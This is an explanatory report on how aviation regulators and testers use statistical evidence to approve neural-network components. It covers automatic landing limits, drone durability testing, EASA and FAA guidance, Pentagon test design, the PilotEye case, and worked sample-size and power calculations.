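For a neural network, φ is hard to justify because retraining can change any output. A history of improvement is weak support because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a falling trend in driver takeovers doesn't show that every update helped, and only the latest update will be in service. They suggest running each new version in simulation and on a library of earlier test cases before release. If the new version handles every recorded approach at least as well as the old one, the assessor has some basis for a high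 φ, but only for conditions like those in the recordings.

The same calculation applies when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) considers a self-driving car tested in winter and then used in summer. Adverse conditions make up 14% of driving scenarios in winter and 9% in summer. The paper sets φ at 90% and θ at 80% for each season, and calculates that 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. After 200 clean summer scenarios, adding the winter record raises confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%.

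Those percentages appear too high to be worst cases. Without the winter record, the basic formula gives 82.7%. With it, at least one prior that satisfies the stated conditions gives 84.7%. The winter evidence may therefore be worth less than reported. The argument also does not work in reverse, because good results in summer give little reason to expect equally good results in winter.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise the usual practice of either accepting old evidence in full or discarding it. Conventional aircraft programmes sometimes discard old evidence too. In February 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Pentagon's top test official had ruled out using hundreds of flight hours from prototypes of Boeing's T-7A trainer. The design had changed too much for those hours to help judge whether the aircraft was effective and suitable for operational use. The Air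 Force planned to buy extra aircraft for testing.

The ruling concerned operational performance rather than a failure rate, but the reasoning is similar. To count some of those hours as evidence, testers would have to identify what the redesign left unchanged and say how confident they were that the rest was no worse. Engineers can compare two versions of an airframe one part at a time. This is harder with a neural network, because retraining can change every learned value even when the layers and connections stay the same.

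## What regulators and standards ask for

Authorities already accept statistical evidence in at least two parts of aviation, automatic landing and small drones, but the rule-makers had conventional systems in mind. The newer documents on AI ask applicants for the same general kinds of evidence but mostly let them choose the numbers.

### Automatic landing

An automatic landing system usually follows a radio signal down to the runway. Even when every part works, gusts and small errors in the signal scatter the touchdown points. The European all-weather rules limit how often this scatter may become dangerous:

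| Event | Limit with all conditions varying as in service | Limit with one condition held at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 metres past the start of the runway | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centreline | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Descent fast enough to reach the structure's load limit | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wing tip touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |

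The right-hand column addresses poor performance that an average can hide. A system that lands well in light winds could meet the first limit while landing badly in strong crosswinds, because strong crosswinds are rare. Holding the crosswind at its maximum reveals those bad landings.

By the rule of three, an applicant would need 3 million landings, none of them short, to show the first limit by counting. Applicants therefore use simulation. Under EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration*, the flights validate the simulation and should cover steady winds up to the limit used in it. If such winds do not occur, the applicant may ask EASA to accept at least four landings in a steady wind of at least 80% of that limit. The applicant must also show that the system is robust near the wind limits it wants in the flight manual.

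Treated as a random sample, four successful landings show only that the failure probability is below 53%, at 95% confidence. They are useful because they check the simulation close to the point where it is most likely to be wrong. Going from 80% to 100% of the wind limit raises the wind speed by 25% and the wind pressure by 56%. Engineers can extrapolate that far because they know the equations of flight and the rules the autopilot follows.

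They also need to know how often each wind occurs. The FAA's *AC 20-191*, a circular on automatic landing, includes one model of headwinds and tailwinds and another of errors in a satellite-based landing signal. It also describes how flight tests and a validated simulation together determine the airport elevation stated in the flight manual. Older American criteria listed the conditions directly: headwinds up to 25 knots, tailwinds up to 10, crosswinds up to 15, moderate turbulence, and a wind that changes by 8 knots per 100 feet over the last 200 feet.

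Much of this could carry over to a learned component. The touchdown limits apply when nothing has broken, so they cover bad landings that occur as a rare result of normal operation. Pai treats missed signs the same way. If a neural network that estimates position from camera images replaced the radio signal, and a conventional autopilot still flew the aircraft, the applicant could model the network's errors and simulate landings as it now does with errors in the signal.

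That error model is hard to supply because no authority publishes an agreed distribution of sun angles, worn markings and dirty lenses comparable to the one for wind. The four-landing option has no obvious equivalent either. A network that works with the sun 12 degrees above the horizon may fail at 10 degrees, and engineers have no equation that rules this out. A developer could still use the scheme, but it would have to justify its own distribution of conditions and fly much closer to the edges of the operational design domain.

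### Small drones

For small drones, the FAA has approved whole aircraft by a method called durability and reliability testing. Its criteria for the M2, a delivery drone made by the American company Matternet, date from 2022 and show how the method works. The applicant flies the drone as it would in service and must finish the programme without any of four events:

- loss of flight
- loss of control
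- loss of containment, meaning that the drone leaves its permitted area
- an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area

This is a zero-failure test with two rules against selective counting. The applicant must report every flight a drone makes after it begins the programme, and the mix of routes and flight profiles must represent the intended operation. The tests must also include the most adverse combinations of weight, wind, temperature and similar conditions, which should make the result somewhat pessimistic.

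The published criteria do not state a number of hours or a confidence level. However, the reasoning that links hours to the people below is simple:

acceptable rate of crashes = acceptable rate of deaths / average number of deaths per crash

Suppose society accepts one death per million flight hours, and a crashing drone kills everyone in an area of 10 square metres. These figures are illustrative, not the FAA's. The average number of deaths per crash is then the average number of people in 10 square metres.

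| People per square kilometre | Acceptable crash rate | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 hours | 300 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |

Ten drones flying eight hours a day would log 3,000 hours in less than six weeks, so the method is practical over sparsely populated land but quickly becomes expensive over a city. Shelter helps because people are safer indoors, though an applicant who relies on this has to justify it.

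The same number of test hours also supports different claims at different levels of confidence. A thousand hours without a crash give an upper limit on the crash rate of one in about 330 hours at 95% confidence, one in 620 at 80%, and one in 1,440 at 50%. An authority that specifies only the number of hours leaves unclear which of these limits it is claiming.

A learned component would fit into this method more easily than into any other existing rule. The test covers the whole aircraft, so the applicant doesn't have to separate the network's failures from those of the motors. The M2 criteria also include relatively few software requirements. The applicant has to test any software that affects safety, control changes and record defects, but doesn't have to match each requirement to a line of code.

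The method still assumes that the crash rate is constant and that the drone stays the same, so retraining the network would restart the count. The four events also leave out errors that happened to do no harm, such as repeatedly misreading a landing site over empty fields. The method depends on a light aircraft and few people below, so it has no equivalent for an airliner.

### EASA's guidance and first proposed rules

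EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with them. EASA calls the paper a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and meeting them does not guarantee approval. Until formal rules exist, EASA can apply the paper to individual projects through a certification review item, a document that records how an applicant and the agency settle a new question.

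The paper's main addition to ordinary development assurance is "learning assurance", which applies the same kind of documented process to data and training. The applicant defines the operational design domain, shows that the data cover it completely and representatively, and keeps separate data for the final test. It must also provide quantified generalisation bounds and then check them against the test data. It also chooses what to record in service, and the measures, thresholds and evaluation periods it will use to check whether its design assumptions still hold.

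EASA does not fix the size or confidence of the bounds, and these choices greatly affect how much test data an applicant needs. Pai's tolerance of 1.2 percentage points at 99.9% confidence takes 26,393 independent images. A tolerance of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence would take 738 and would also provide a quantified bound. EASA would presumably reject a bound too loose for the safety objective, but the applicant makes the first proposal and has good reason to start with the bound that needs fewer images.

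The requirement for bounds is also hard to meet for deep networks, the systems that most need it. In the MLEAP experiments, which EASA managed, theoretical bounds were too loose to use for these networks. An applicant can instead use a bound calculated from a separate test data set.

An evaluation period can be too short to reveal a change in the rate of a rare failure. Suppose the rate doubles from one in 100,000 flights to two in 100,000, and the operator reviews the record every 10,000 flights. The operator will see no failure in 90% of periods at the old rate and in 82% at the new one, so a single review provides almost no evidence of the change. To detect the change, the applicant would have to choose a much longer period or monitor something that happens more often, such as brief losses of detection.

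The Concept Paper allows for safeguards where the evidence falls short. After planning everything else, the applicant decides whether the learning assurance and the explanations of the network's behaviour are sufficient, or whether the remaining risk requires another layer of protection, such as a run-time monitor. EASA does not give a formula for how much testing such a monitor replaces.

#### The rules in preparation

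EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking, bases the new rules on Issue 02. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and says its immediate purpose is to respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of technology and as the first comprehensive attempt at a framework for all parts of aviation.

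The AI Act helps explain the lack of numerical requirements. It requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the purpose. It also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must declare the accuracy achieved. The Act can hardly set a single error rate because it covers both recruitment software and machinery. An aviation authority could set error rates, since it already has severity classes with probabilities attached, but EASA's proposal sets general standards and leaves individual parts of aviation to a second proposal.

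In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) summarised what it expects of an applicant. The evidence should show that the system performs its intended function reliably within its declared domain, with a clear link to the safety assessment. EASA suggests that authorities ask:

- how the applicant selected and labelled its data, and whether they are representative
- whether the validation covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions
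- how the applicant verified that the model generalises and is robust
- how the operator will detect declining performance and changes in the data after the system enters service

It also calls for assurance in proportion to the risk and the reliance placed on the system, and does not allow the use of AI to lower safety expectations. The summary gives no confidence level or sample size.

The same paper covers AI-based tools that approved organisations use in their work. A tool needs qualification, a formal demonstration that it can be trusted, if people rely on its output unchecked, but may not need it if they independently check everything the tool produces. Such tools could directly affect the statistics, because a developer might use a second network to label test images, and that network's mistakes would limit how low an error rate the test could establish.

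On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and asked for comments by 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules (EASA, 2026). It also covers Level 3 systems, which may operate with the human supervisor at a distance or with none present. The statistical question is harder for these systems because the applicant can no longer count on a pilot to notice an error.

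*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period on the first proposed rules closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) places this work in a phase from 2024 to 2027. For now, EASA's numbers come from individual projects.

### The joint industry standard

Aviation authorities usually recognise standards written by industry committees, such as DO-178C for software, and rarely write detailed engineering methods themselves. In 2019, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe set up a joint committee to write the equivalent standard for machine learning, which will be numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324.

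The standard has not been published yet. In August 2025 the drafting group was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. The European committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA based on the seventh draft of the standard, describes a first issue that covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. The first issue applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems. The highest development assurance level it allows is C, which corresponds to major failures.

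Even within this cautious scope, a test campaign cannot show that a system meets the limit for major failures on a large aeroplane, because that would take 300,000 failure-free hours.

A learned component restricted to level C can still be part of a function whose failure would be catastrophic. ARP4754A, the industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, allows such a function to have two independent parts. If developers build one to level A, they may build the other to a level as low as C, provided that its own errors would cause no worse than major harm. A learned component could therefore guide an aircraft while a level A monitor keeps it within limits. This arrangement formalises run-time assurance and relies on the same assumption, that nothing will make both parts fail at once.

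The committee's view of errors is less clear. According to the presentation, a deployed model is software, so it is either correct and qualified, possibly with known open problems, or incorrect and not qualified. Only the supporting hardware fails at random. This follows the older convention that software has no failure rate. But SAE International and EUROCAE also call their approach performance-based, and describe safety in machine learning as meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error.

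The two positions are compatible if "correct" means that the network meets a requirement that itself allows errors. In Pai's example, a network that misses the sign in 9% of images is correct, because the requirement allows 10%. However, a developer can only estimate the error rate from a sample, so somebody must decide how confident to be that the true rate is below 10%, which is the same statistical question. Pai avoids the ambiguity by putting the error rate into the fault tree.

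### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and planned work but contains no test requirements. The FAA wants to work within the existing certification system, begin with less critical uses, and rely on industry standards where they exist. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers have frozen, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Nearly all statistical methods for fixed components apply only to learned AI.

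The FAA decides what evidence to require project by project, usually in issue papers that it agrees on with the applicant. This lets it require more evidence where the learned component matters more. But companies generally keep issue papers confidential, so the next applicant cannot see how many encounters or what confidence level the FAA required of the last one.

The research behind future guidance is also unsettled. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, evaluates current verification methods and describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that the FAA and EASA are still developing guidance, and that developers will have to identify the situations in which confidence in a model decreases and show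 that those situations do not create unacceptable risks.

### What the Pentagon asks for

The military instead divides the problem between two groups. Airworthiness and system safety specialists decide whether an aircraft is safe to fly, and operational testers, who work separately from the developers, decide whether it does its job in realistic conditions.

The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks hardware hazards by severity and probability, much as civil rules do. For software, it replaces probability with the software's degree of control. Software that can cause an accident before anything else could intervene gets the most demanding category. If independent mechanisms leave time to detect the error and respond, the category is lower and requires less analysis and testing. The standard thus explicitly credits a safeguard by changing the category rather than by assigning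 a failure rate. On the X-62A, the safety trips and the safety pilot are the safeguards for each new agent.

Since 2010, the Pentagon's operational test director has issued guidance asking for statistically designed experiments in operational testing. The test team states its goal, chooses measurable results, lists the conditions that might affect them, and varies those conditions in a planned way. In its plan, the team reports the test's confidence and its power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, with a companion on validating simulations. A guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems followed in February 2025. The required confidence and power still depend on the individual programme and its risks.

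Suppose a learned interceptor succeeds in 90% of attempts with the sun behind it but only 60% when facing the sun. A test team plans 16 attempts in each condition. At 80% confidence, which military testers often use, the test has about a 76% chance of detecting the difference. At 95% confidence, the chance drops to about 50%.

Measuring errors is again more efficient than counting successes. If success means finishing within a set distance of the right position, and the errors are normally distributed, a fall in the success rate from 90% to 60% means the average error has shifted by about one standard deviation. Comparing the measured errors from the same 32 flights gives the team about an 80% chance of detecting that shift at 95% confidence.

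Such a test is good at finding weaknesses, but it does not directly give a failure rate in service. The overall success rate across the 32 attempts would be about 75%, but the rate in service would be 87% if the aircraft faced the sun in only a tenth of real attempts. To estimate the rate in service, the team has to reweight the results, as in importance sampling, which requires knowing how often each condition occurs. EASA instead emphasizes representative data, which give the overall rate directly because they contain the conditions in the right proportions, but may include very few of the difficult cases.

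#### The 2025 cuts

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the operational test director's office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The order did not change the statistical methods in the Pentagon's manuals. US law still required the director to approve the operational test plans of major programmes, so the office kept the power it had used a few months earlier to reject the hours flown by the T-7A prototypes. But it lost most of the people who check such plans.

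A smaller staff is more likely to affect how well test plans are reviewed than how many flights they contain, because the services run the tests. Specialists need time to work out whether 32 flights can detect a weakness, or whether a simulation matches the flights well enough. With about half the staff and no contractors, the office will probably have to examine fewer plans in detail or rely more on the services' own calculations. The timing is bad for learned systems, because reviewers have few earlier programmes to copy.

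### The regimes compared

Only the rules for automatic landing set a failure probability for the applicant to meet. The others set a process, a method or a list of questions, and the applicant and the authority agree on the failure probability.

| Regime | Unit of test | Required probability or confidence | Credit for simulation | Credit for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | One landing | Fixed probabilities, such as 1 in a million | Large, once flights have validated it | Separate analysis covers equipment failures |
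| Small drones, FAA | Flight hours of the whole aircraft | None in the published criteria, though the hours imply one | None towards the failure-free flights | An emergency landing inside the recovery area does not count as a failure |
| EASA's Concept Paper and proposed rules | The applicant chooses | The applicant proposes a bound and its confidence | No fixed amount | An extra layer of protection can cover remaining risk |
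| ED-324/ARP6983, draft | Set in the system's requirements | Performance thresholds for each system | No fixed amount | An independent level A part may allow level C for the learned part |
| FAA roadmap | Agreed for each project | Agreed for each project | Agreed for each project | Agreed for each project |
| Pentagon | Usually a mission, flight or test point | Confidence and power stated in each test plan | Allowed after validation | A lower software category |

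Because the units of test differ, the same camera system could satisfy one regime and fail another on the same data.

### The first approval

The most likely first case in civil aviation is PilotEye, which uses a camera and neural networks to spot other aircraft, including gliders without transponders. Daedalean developed it with the American manufacturer Avidyne, and the helicopter version is called Ailumina Vista. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reports that Daedalean sought level C approval for both, with the FAA and EASA reviewing them together, and expected to finish by the end of 2025.

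That did not happen on schedule. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, published in autumn 2025, reports that the system had passed two of four audits and that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. Destinus (2026), a drone manufacturer, completed its purchase of Daedalean in January for 180 million Swiss francs and said that civil work would continue. There appears to have been no public announcement of an approval since then, so PilotEye was probably still uncertified in October 2026.

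In a normal software review, the first two audits cover planning and development. The third examines verification, which would include most of the statistical evidence. The two passed audits therefore show that both regulators accepted the plan and the development work so far, but not that the network detects aircraft reliably enough.

In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, Scerri (2025) interviewed Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, about the method. To collect data, the company flew an aircraft and a helicopter over regions of Europe and the United States ranging from deserts to mountains. It trained the network on one data set, verified it on a separate one and then locked it. The network can be updated, but AOPA reports that the company tests each update before mechanics install it on the ground.

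These steps provide a frozen network and test data not used in training, which are basic conditions for a confidence bound. Neither Scerri nor AOPA gives the number of encounters, the share of aircraft missed or the confidence level. AOPA notes that performance declines as visibility worsens, while Gouverneur told Scerri that each camera still works effectively with insects or dust on the lens. A single detection rate would therefore be hard to interpret without the conditions it applies to.

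PilotEye's safety case is easier to make because the system adds to existing ways of avoiding traffic, and a pilot who gets no warning can still look out of the window. This argument weakens if pilots come to rely on the system and look out less, and testing the network alone would not show whether they do.

Suppose a light aeroplane comes near an aircraft without a transponder once every ten hours, and missing one is a major failure, which may happen no more than once in 10,000 hours. PilotEye could then miss no more than one such aircraft in 1,000. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, or 30,000 hours of ordinary flying. A second aircraft that flew ten planned passes an hour would reduce this to 300 hours, but the passes would have to match real encounters in angle, distance, background and light.

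## How testers weigh rigour against practicality

Most of these regimes do not specify the required probability and confidence, so testers often have to decide whether a confidence bound is worth computing. Little research describes how they decide, and there appears to be no published survey of the statistical methods flight testers use for learned systems. The evidence consists of one study of flight test crews in general, a committee inquiry into Air Force testing, and testers' talks, interviews and articles.

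### What flight testers report

*Uncovering Test Pilots' Risk Framework* (Luther, Gunawan and Nguyen, 2023) reports data from a survey and interviews of experimental flight test crews in late 2022. The study based on this work, *Uncovering the Test Pilots' Risk Management Framework* (2026), had a survey sample of 49 and a validation sample of 21, and also observed crews at work.

The study found that crews use two kinds of method side by side. Where part of a system behaves repeatably, they use statistics, including Bayesian methods. Where the system is new and nobody knows enough to calculate a hazard's probability, they use precautionary controls and the rules of thumb of experienced colleagues. Participants commonly said their companies required them to work with probabilities, but participants treated the resulting figures with caution, or ignored them when they were clearly unsuitable.

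The study is better evidence that both habits exist than of how common they are. Even if the 49 participants were a random sample of the profession, a survey result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The survey also predates most flights of learned agents, and it covered hazards during testing rather than failure rates in service.

Luther, Gunawan and Nguyen (2024), in *Identifying Effective Tools for Risk Management of Complex Systems*, say that "cultural lore" guides the testers' set of tools. That is a weakness for testing neural networks, because lore comes from experience and few testers have much experience with networks. Training has started to change this. Epperly and Rodriguez (2025), in *Air Force Test Pilot School Collaborates with DAF-MIT AI Accelerator*, report that the school now plans to send every class on an AI course, and that the August 2025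 course lasted two weeks. They mention programming small robotic cars and detecting anomalies, but not choosing a sample size.

The president of the Society of Flight Test Engineers, a retired US Navy captain, separates the two kinds of method in much the same way. In a 2025 talk published by the Flight Test Safety Committee, he said that statistics and past records work when testers know what they do not know, but that complex systems require non-statistical methods. A year later, an audience member at another talk, SETP's *Flight Test in Complex Domain The Human Performance Challenge*, asked him how testers can be sure they have tested a complex system enough. "I don't have an answer," he replied. He recommended the kind of hazard analysis that Hobbs and colleagues used and a paper on Bayesian reasoning by an Air Force general, but said that neither fully answers the question.

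### The National Academies inquiry

The most thorough inquiry is the National Academies' report *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), for which an expert committee examined whether the Air Force could test AI rigorously. The committee interviewed Air Force test leaders and heard from Pentagon officials, defence contractors, the chip maker NVIDIA and a group writing an international standard. It did not survey testers, so its findings reflect what a fairly small number of senior people told it.

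The chapter on current practice, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, found that the Department of the Air Force (DAF) had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. An official from the Pentagon's operational test office told the committee that the office's established test designs were insufficient for AI and that it had no proven replacements. The office issued its manual on the subject more than a year later.

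The committee concluded that the amount of testing needed depends on urgency, risk, scale and what the users require, and that users have as much say in it as developers and testers do. It did not recommend a sample size or a confidence level. It encouraged commanders to "field to learn", which means giving users a system after rigorous initial tests and improving it from their reports. But it also advised them to lean towards caution until they had more experience with AI, which is compatible with fielding to learn only when early failures do little harm.

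The committee agreed with the test office that any substantive change to a safety-critical system requires a new operational test before release, possibly in simulation. It expected that later versions would usually need shorter tests. That expectation is reasonable for a small correction to conventional code but optimistic for a retrained network, whose outputs may change on any input.

It also expected users to gain confidence in a system for high-risk tasks by watching it succeed at low-risk ones. People probably do behave this way, but their reasoning is sound only if the same weaknesses would show up in both kinds of task. For example, a network that reliably finds parked aircraft in daylight photographs may have weaknesses that appear only during a landing in low sun.

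### A confidence level for every safety claim

According to an article in Aerospace Testing International, competent laboratories are never completely certain of a result, so they identify the sources of uncertainty and report its size and confidence level with the result. The user can then judge the risk. A team following this practice for a learned component would attach a confidence level to every safety claim.

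The best objection is that the stated confidence level may be false. A laboratory can measure the strength of a bracket repeatedly under controlled conditions, but a flight test team may have only 20 sorties spread over five versions of its software. The team cannot calculate a valid 95% bound for the latest version from all 20 sorties, and a precise figure would make weak evidence look strong. The crews in the Luther study who distrusted mandatory probabilities had a similar complaint.

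Supporters can reply that people may still infer a number when none is given. A manager who reads "20 successful sorties" may well conclude that the system almost never fails, although a component that fails on one sortie in ten would complete 20 without a failure about 12% of the time. The reply is correct, but a team with no valid bound must be free to say so and explain why. With that change, the position is the right default for any claim about how often something fails.

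### Judgement, build-up and safeguards

Other testers argue that when the sample is too small, safety has to come from how the team conducts the test. James Valpiani, the commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that a learned program may respond in two completely different ways when asked to do the same thing twice. The difficulty remains even with a frozen network, because no two flights produce identical inputs. Valpiani's solution was the protection built into the X-62A.

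*The Right Stuff for AI*, a 2023 article by former flight test engineer O'Connor, explains that build-up starts in the "heart of the envelope", the conditions in which testers trust the design and its models most, and that testers later use the results to set limits for ordinary operators. Some testers also put a pilot in the aircraft first. In the Flight Test Safety Committee workshop talk *Optionally Pilot Vehicle as Means to De Risk Autonomous UAS Testing*, a light-aircraft manufacturer described flying a crewed version to reduce the unknowns of the uncrewed one.

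Build-up relies on behaviour changing gradually from one step to the next, but a network's behaviour may change abruptly. O'Connor concedes that an AI system can have a more complicated envelope than an aircraft and can behave badly even far from the envelope's edges. An envelope defined by four conditions, each with two extremes, has 16 corners. With ten conditions it has 1,024, too many for any team to approach each one in small steps.

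Outsiders also find it hard to check judgement. *Flight Test Safety Fact 20 03*, a 2020 newsletter from the Flight Test Safety Committee, refers to a flight test accident rate that had not fallen in a decade, although this may only be because aircraft became harder to test as fast as the methods improved.

Defenders of judgement can answer that they are only deciding whether to fly the next sortie, with a safety pilot and a way to stop, and that this takes much less evidence than approving the system for service. Under a uniform prior, 20 sorties without a failure give a 95% chance that the next one will also succeed, but only about a 0.2% chance that the next 10,000 all will. This argument is convincing for the test programme, but it does not justify removing the safety pilot, whose presence was part of the reason for accepting so little evidence.

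The society president's division between statistical and non-statistical methods also seems too sharp. A team can estimate how often a frozen network fails without understanding why, as long as the team has enough independent and representative trials. Complexity makes such trials harder to obtain and choose, but it does not rule out statistical methods.

### Statistics for planning and comparison

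A third group uses statistics to decide which conditions to fly and to compare the results, without claiming a failure rate. Their approach is close to the Pentagon's guidance on designed experiments. *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation* (2023), a guide for practitioners, describes how to estimate the effect of each test condition and give each estimate a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval.

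A comparison of conditions does not show whether dangerous failures are rare enough, which the authority still has to decide. Readers may also take "no significant difference" to mean that a condition has no effect, when the test was too small to reveal one.

Testers can reply that 20 or 40 sorties would not establish a very low failure rate anyway. If the flights show that low sun doubles the position error, engineers can improve the component or prohibit its use in low sun. Either change probably makes the system safer, though nobody can say by how much. This argument holds when simulation, service experience or an independently verified monitor supports the claim about rare failures. If nothing else supports it, the approval rests on judgement, and the safety case should state this.

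### What a designed experiment can detect

Suppose a neural network uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline. The test team has 20 sorties, each yielding one usable approach, and measures the network's error at a fixed point on each approach. Under unchanged conditions, the errors have a standard deviation of 2 metres.

The team wants to know how four conditions affect the error: light or strong crosswind, high or low sun, fresh or worn runway markings, and clear or hazy air. A full factorial design flies every combination, which takes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sorties. The team uses the remaining four sorties to repeat one approach with every condition at the middle of its range. These repeats show how much results vary under the same conditions, and whether the error at the middle differs from what the team would expect from the results at the extremes.

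Every one of the 16 sorties provides evidence about all four conditions. Eight have low sun and eight have high sun, and the other three conditions are balanced within each group. The estimated effect of low sun is the difference between the two averages, and its standard error is

2 metres × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 1 metre

If the team instead changed one condition at a time from a common baseline, it would need 40 sorties for the same precision, with eight at the baseline and eight for each change.

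Testing one factor at a time would also miss effects that occur only when conditions combine. Suppose low sun adds 4 metres to the error, but only when the markings are worn. A team that tests low sun with fresh markings, and worn markings with high sun, will not see this extra error. In the factorial design, four sorties combine low sun with worn markings.

The table gives the design's power to detect changes of different sizes, assuming normally distributed errors and no extra effects from combinations of three or more conditions.

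| True change in average error | Power at 95% confidence | Power at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 42% | 73% |
| 3 metres | 75% | 94% |
| 4 metres | 94% | Over 99% |

A lower confidence level makes real effects easier to find but produces more false alarms. The design tests four conditions and the six pairs of them. If none has an effect, the team has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when it tests each at 95% confidence, and about 90% at 80%. That risk may be acceptable when a false alarm means one extra sortie, but not when it leads to a redesign.

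Recording only success or failure loses most of this power. If all eight high-sun approaches succeed, at least five of the eight low-sun approaches must fail for the difference to reach 95% confidence in the usual two-sided exact test.

A small test is unlikely to reveal rare failures, whatever its design. If the network fails on one approach in 1,000, a test of 20 sorties has only about a 2% chance of including a failure. A factorial design improves those odds only if the failures are concentrated in conditions that are more common in the test than in operational flying.

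### Three ways to spend 20 sorties

The team could instead fly one condition 20 times, or use the sorties to check a simulator. If no sortie produces a failure, the 95% upper limit is 14% in every case, but it applies to a different quantity each time. The table assumes that the approaches are independent and that the network does not change between them.

| Plan | Claim from the count | Claim from the measured errors | Main gap |
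|---|---|---|---|
| One condition, 20 times | The network fails on fewer than 14% of approaches in that condition | On one side, 99% of errors lie within 3.3 standard deviations of the average, if they follow a normal curve | Every other condition |
| Factorial design | Averaged equally over the sorties flown, the failure probability is below 14% | Which conditions change the average error by several metres | The failure rate in any one combination |
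| Simulator check | The simulator gives the wrong outcome on fewer than 14% of such approaches | The simulator's average error, to within about half a standard deviation of the differences | Conditions with no flights to compare |

Flying one condition 20 times makes sense when the decision depends mainly on that condition. For example, an applicant might need to know how the system behaves at the maximum crosswind and have good reason to believe that lighter winds are easier. But with a learned component, the team rarely knows the worst condition beforehand.

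The factorial design covers a wider range of conditions but provides little evidence about any one combination. After a single failure-free approach in strong wind, low sun, haze and worn markings, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability in those conditions is still 95%. The 14% limit on the average failure probability also weights all combinations equally, including extreme ones that operators might meet only once a year.

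Checking the simulator could eventually support the largest claim, because the team could then run millions of simulated approaches. But that claim would also rest on the earlier calculations' assumptions about the simulator's errors.

The team can combine the second and third plans by recording the conditions on each factorial sortie, recreating the flight in the simulator and comparing the errors in flight and simulation. For a learned component whose weaknesses are unknown, this is usually the best use of 20 sorties, because it can reveal both the conditions in which the network performs poorly and those that the simulator reproduces badly. The extra cost is mainly for instruments and analysis.

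The team should also fly the combinations in random order as far as the weather allows. If it flies all the low-sun approaches last and someone adjusts the camera halfway through, it cannot tell whether the sun or the camera caused a change in the results.

### What settles the choice in practice

How much rigour testers need depends mostly on how severe a failure would be and whether the harm could be undone. The society president said that Anduril, an American manufacturer of uncrewed aircraft, flies its aircraft mainly to learn how a system behaves and sometimes accepts losing one. Each failure then costs money but provides information. With a crew on board, a fatal failure leaves no chance to learn and try again. Failure rates are therefore easiest to measure when failures do the least harm, and crewed programmes have to rely more on precautions.

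Testers should compare the cost of another sortie with what it could change. Going from 20 clean sorties to 40 lowers the upper limit on the failure rate from 14% to 7%. Nine more clean sorties are enough if the requirement is one failure in ten approaches. If it is one in 10,000, even the extra 20 make little difference, and the money would be better spent on the simulator or the monitor.

Teams can also save sorties by analysing data as they arrive. The society president described an Air Force team that used AI to build models from incoming flight data and dropped about 10% of its test points, a saving that paid for the tool. Skipping points is safest when behaviour varies smoothly, because a model fitted to nearby points gives little warning of an isolated failure at a skipped point.

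When software changes quickly, testers have more reason to rely on safeguards and comparisons than on statistical bounds, because only sorties flown with the final version support a claim about that version. If developers update the network after every five of the 20 sorties, the last five support an upper limit of 45% on the probability of failure per sortie.

A safeguard can justify testing a neural network less only if someone has verified the safeguard separately. NVIDIA proposed to the National Academies committee that engineers pair a network with rule-based software, because two neural networks may fail for the same reason. An arbiter program would choose between the network's output and the software's. If the network and the software each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses.

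However, that figure also requires the arbiter to choose correctly whenever one part is wrong, which happens about twice in 1,000 uses. If the arbiter chooses the wrong output in 1% of those cases, the system fails about 21 times in a million. Twenty sorties without a failure would provide almost no evidence about such an arbiter, because it would probably never have to reject a wrong output.

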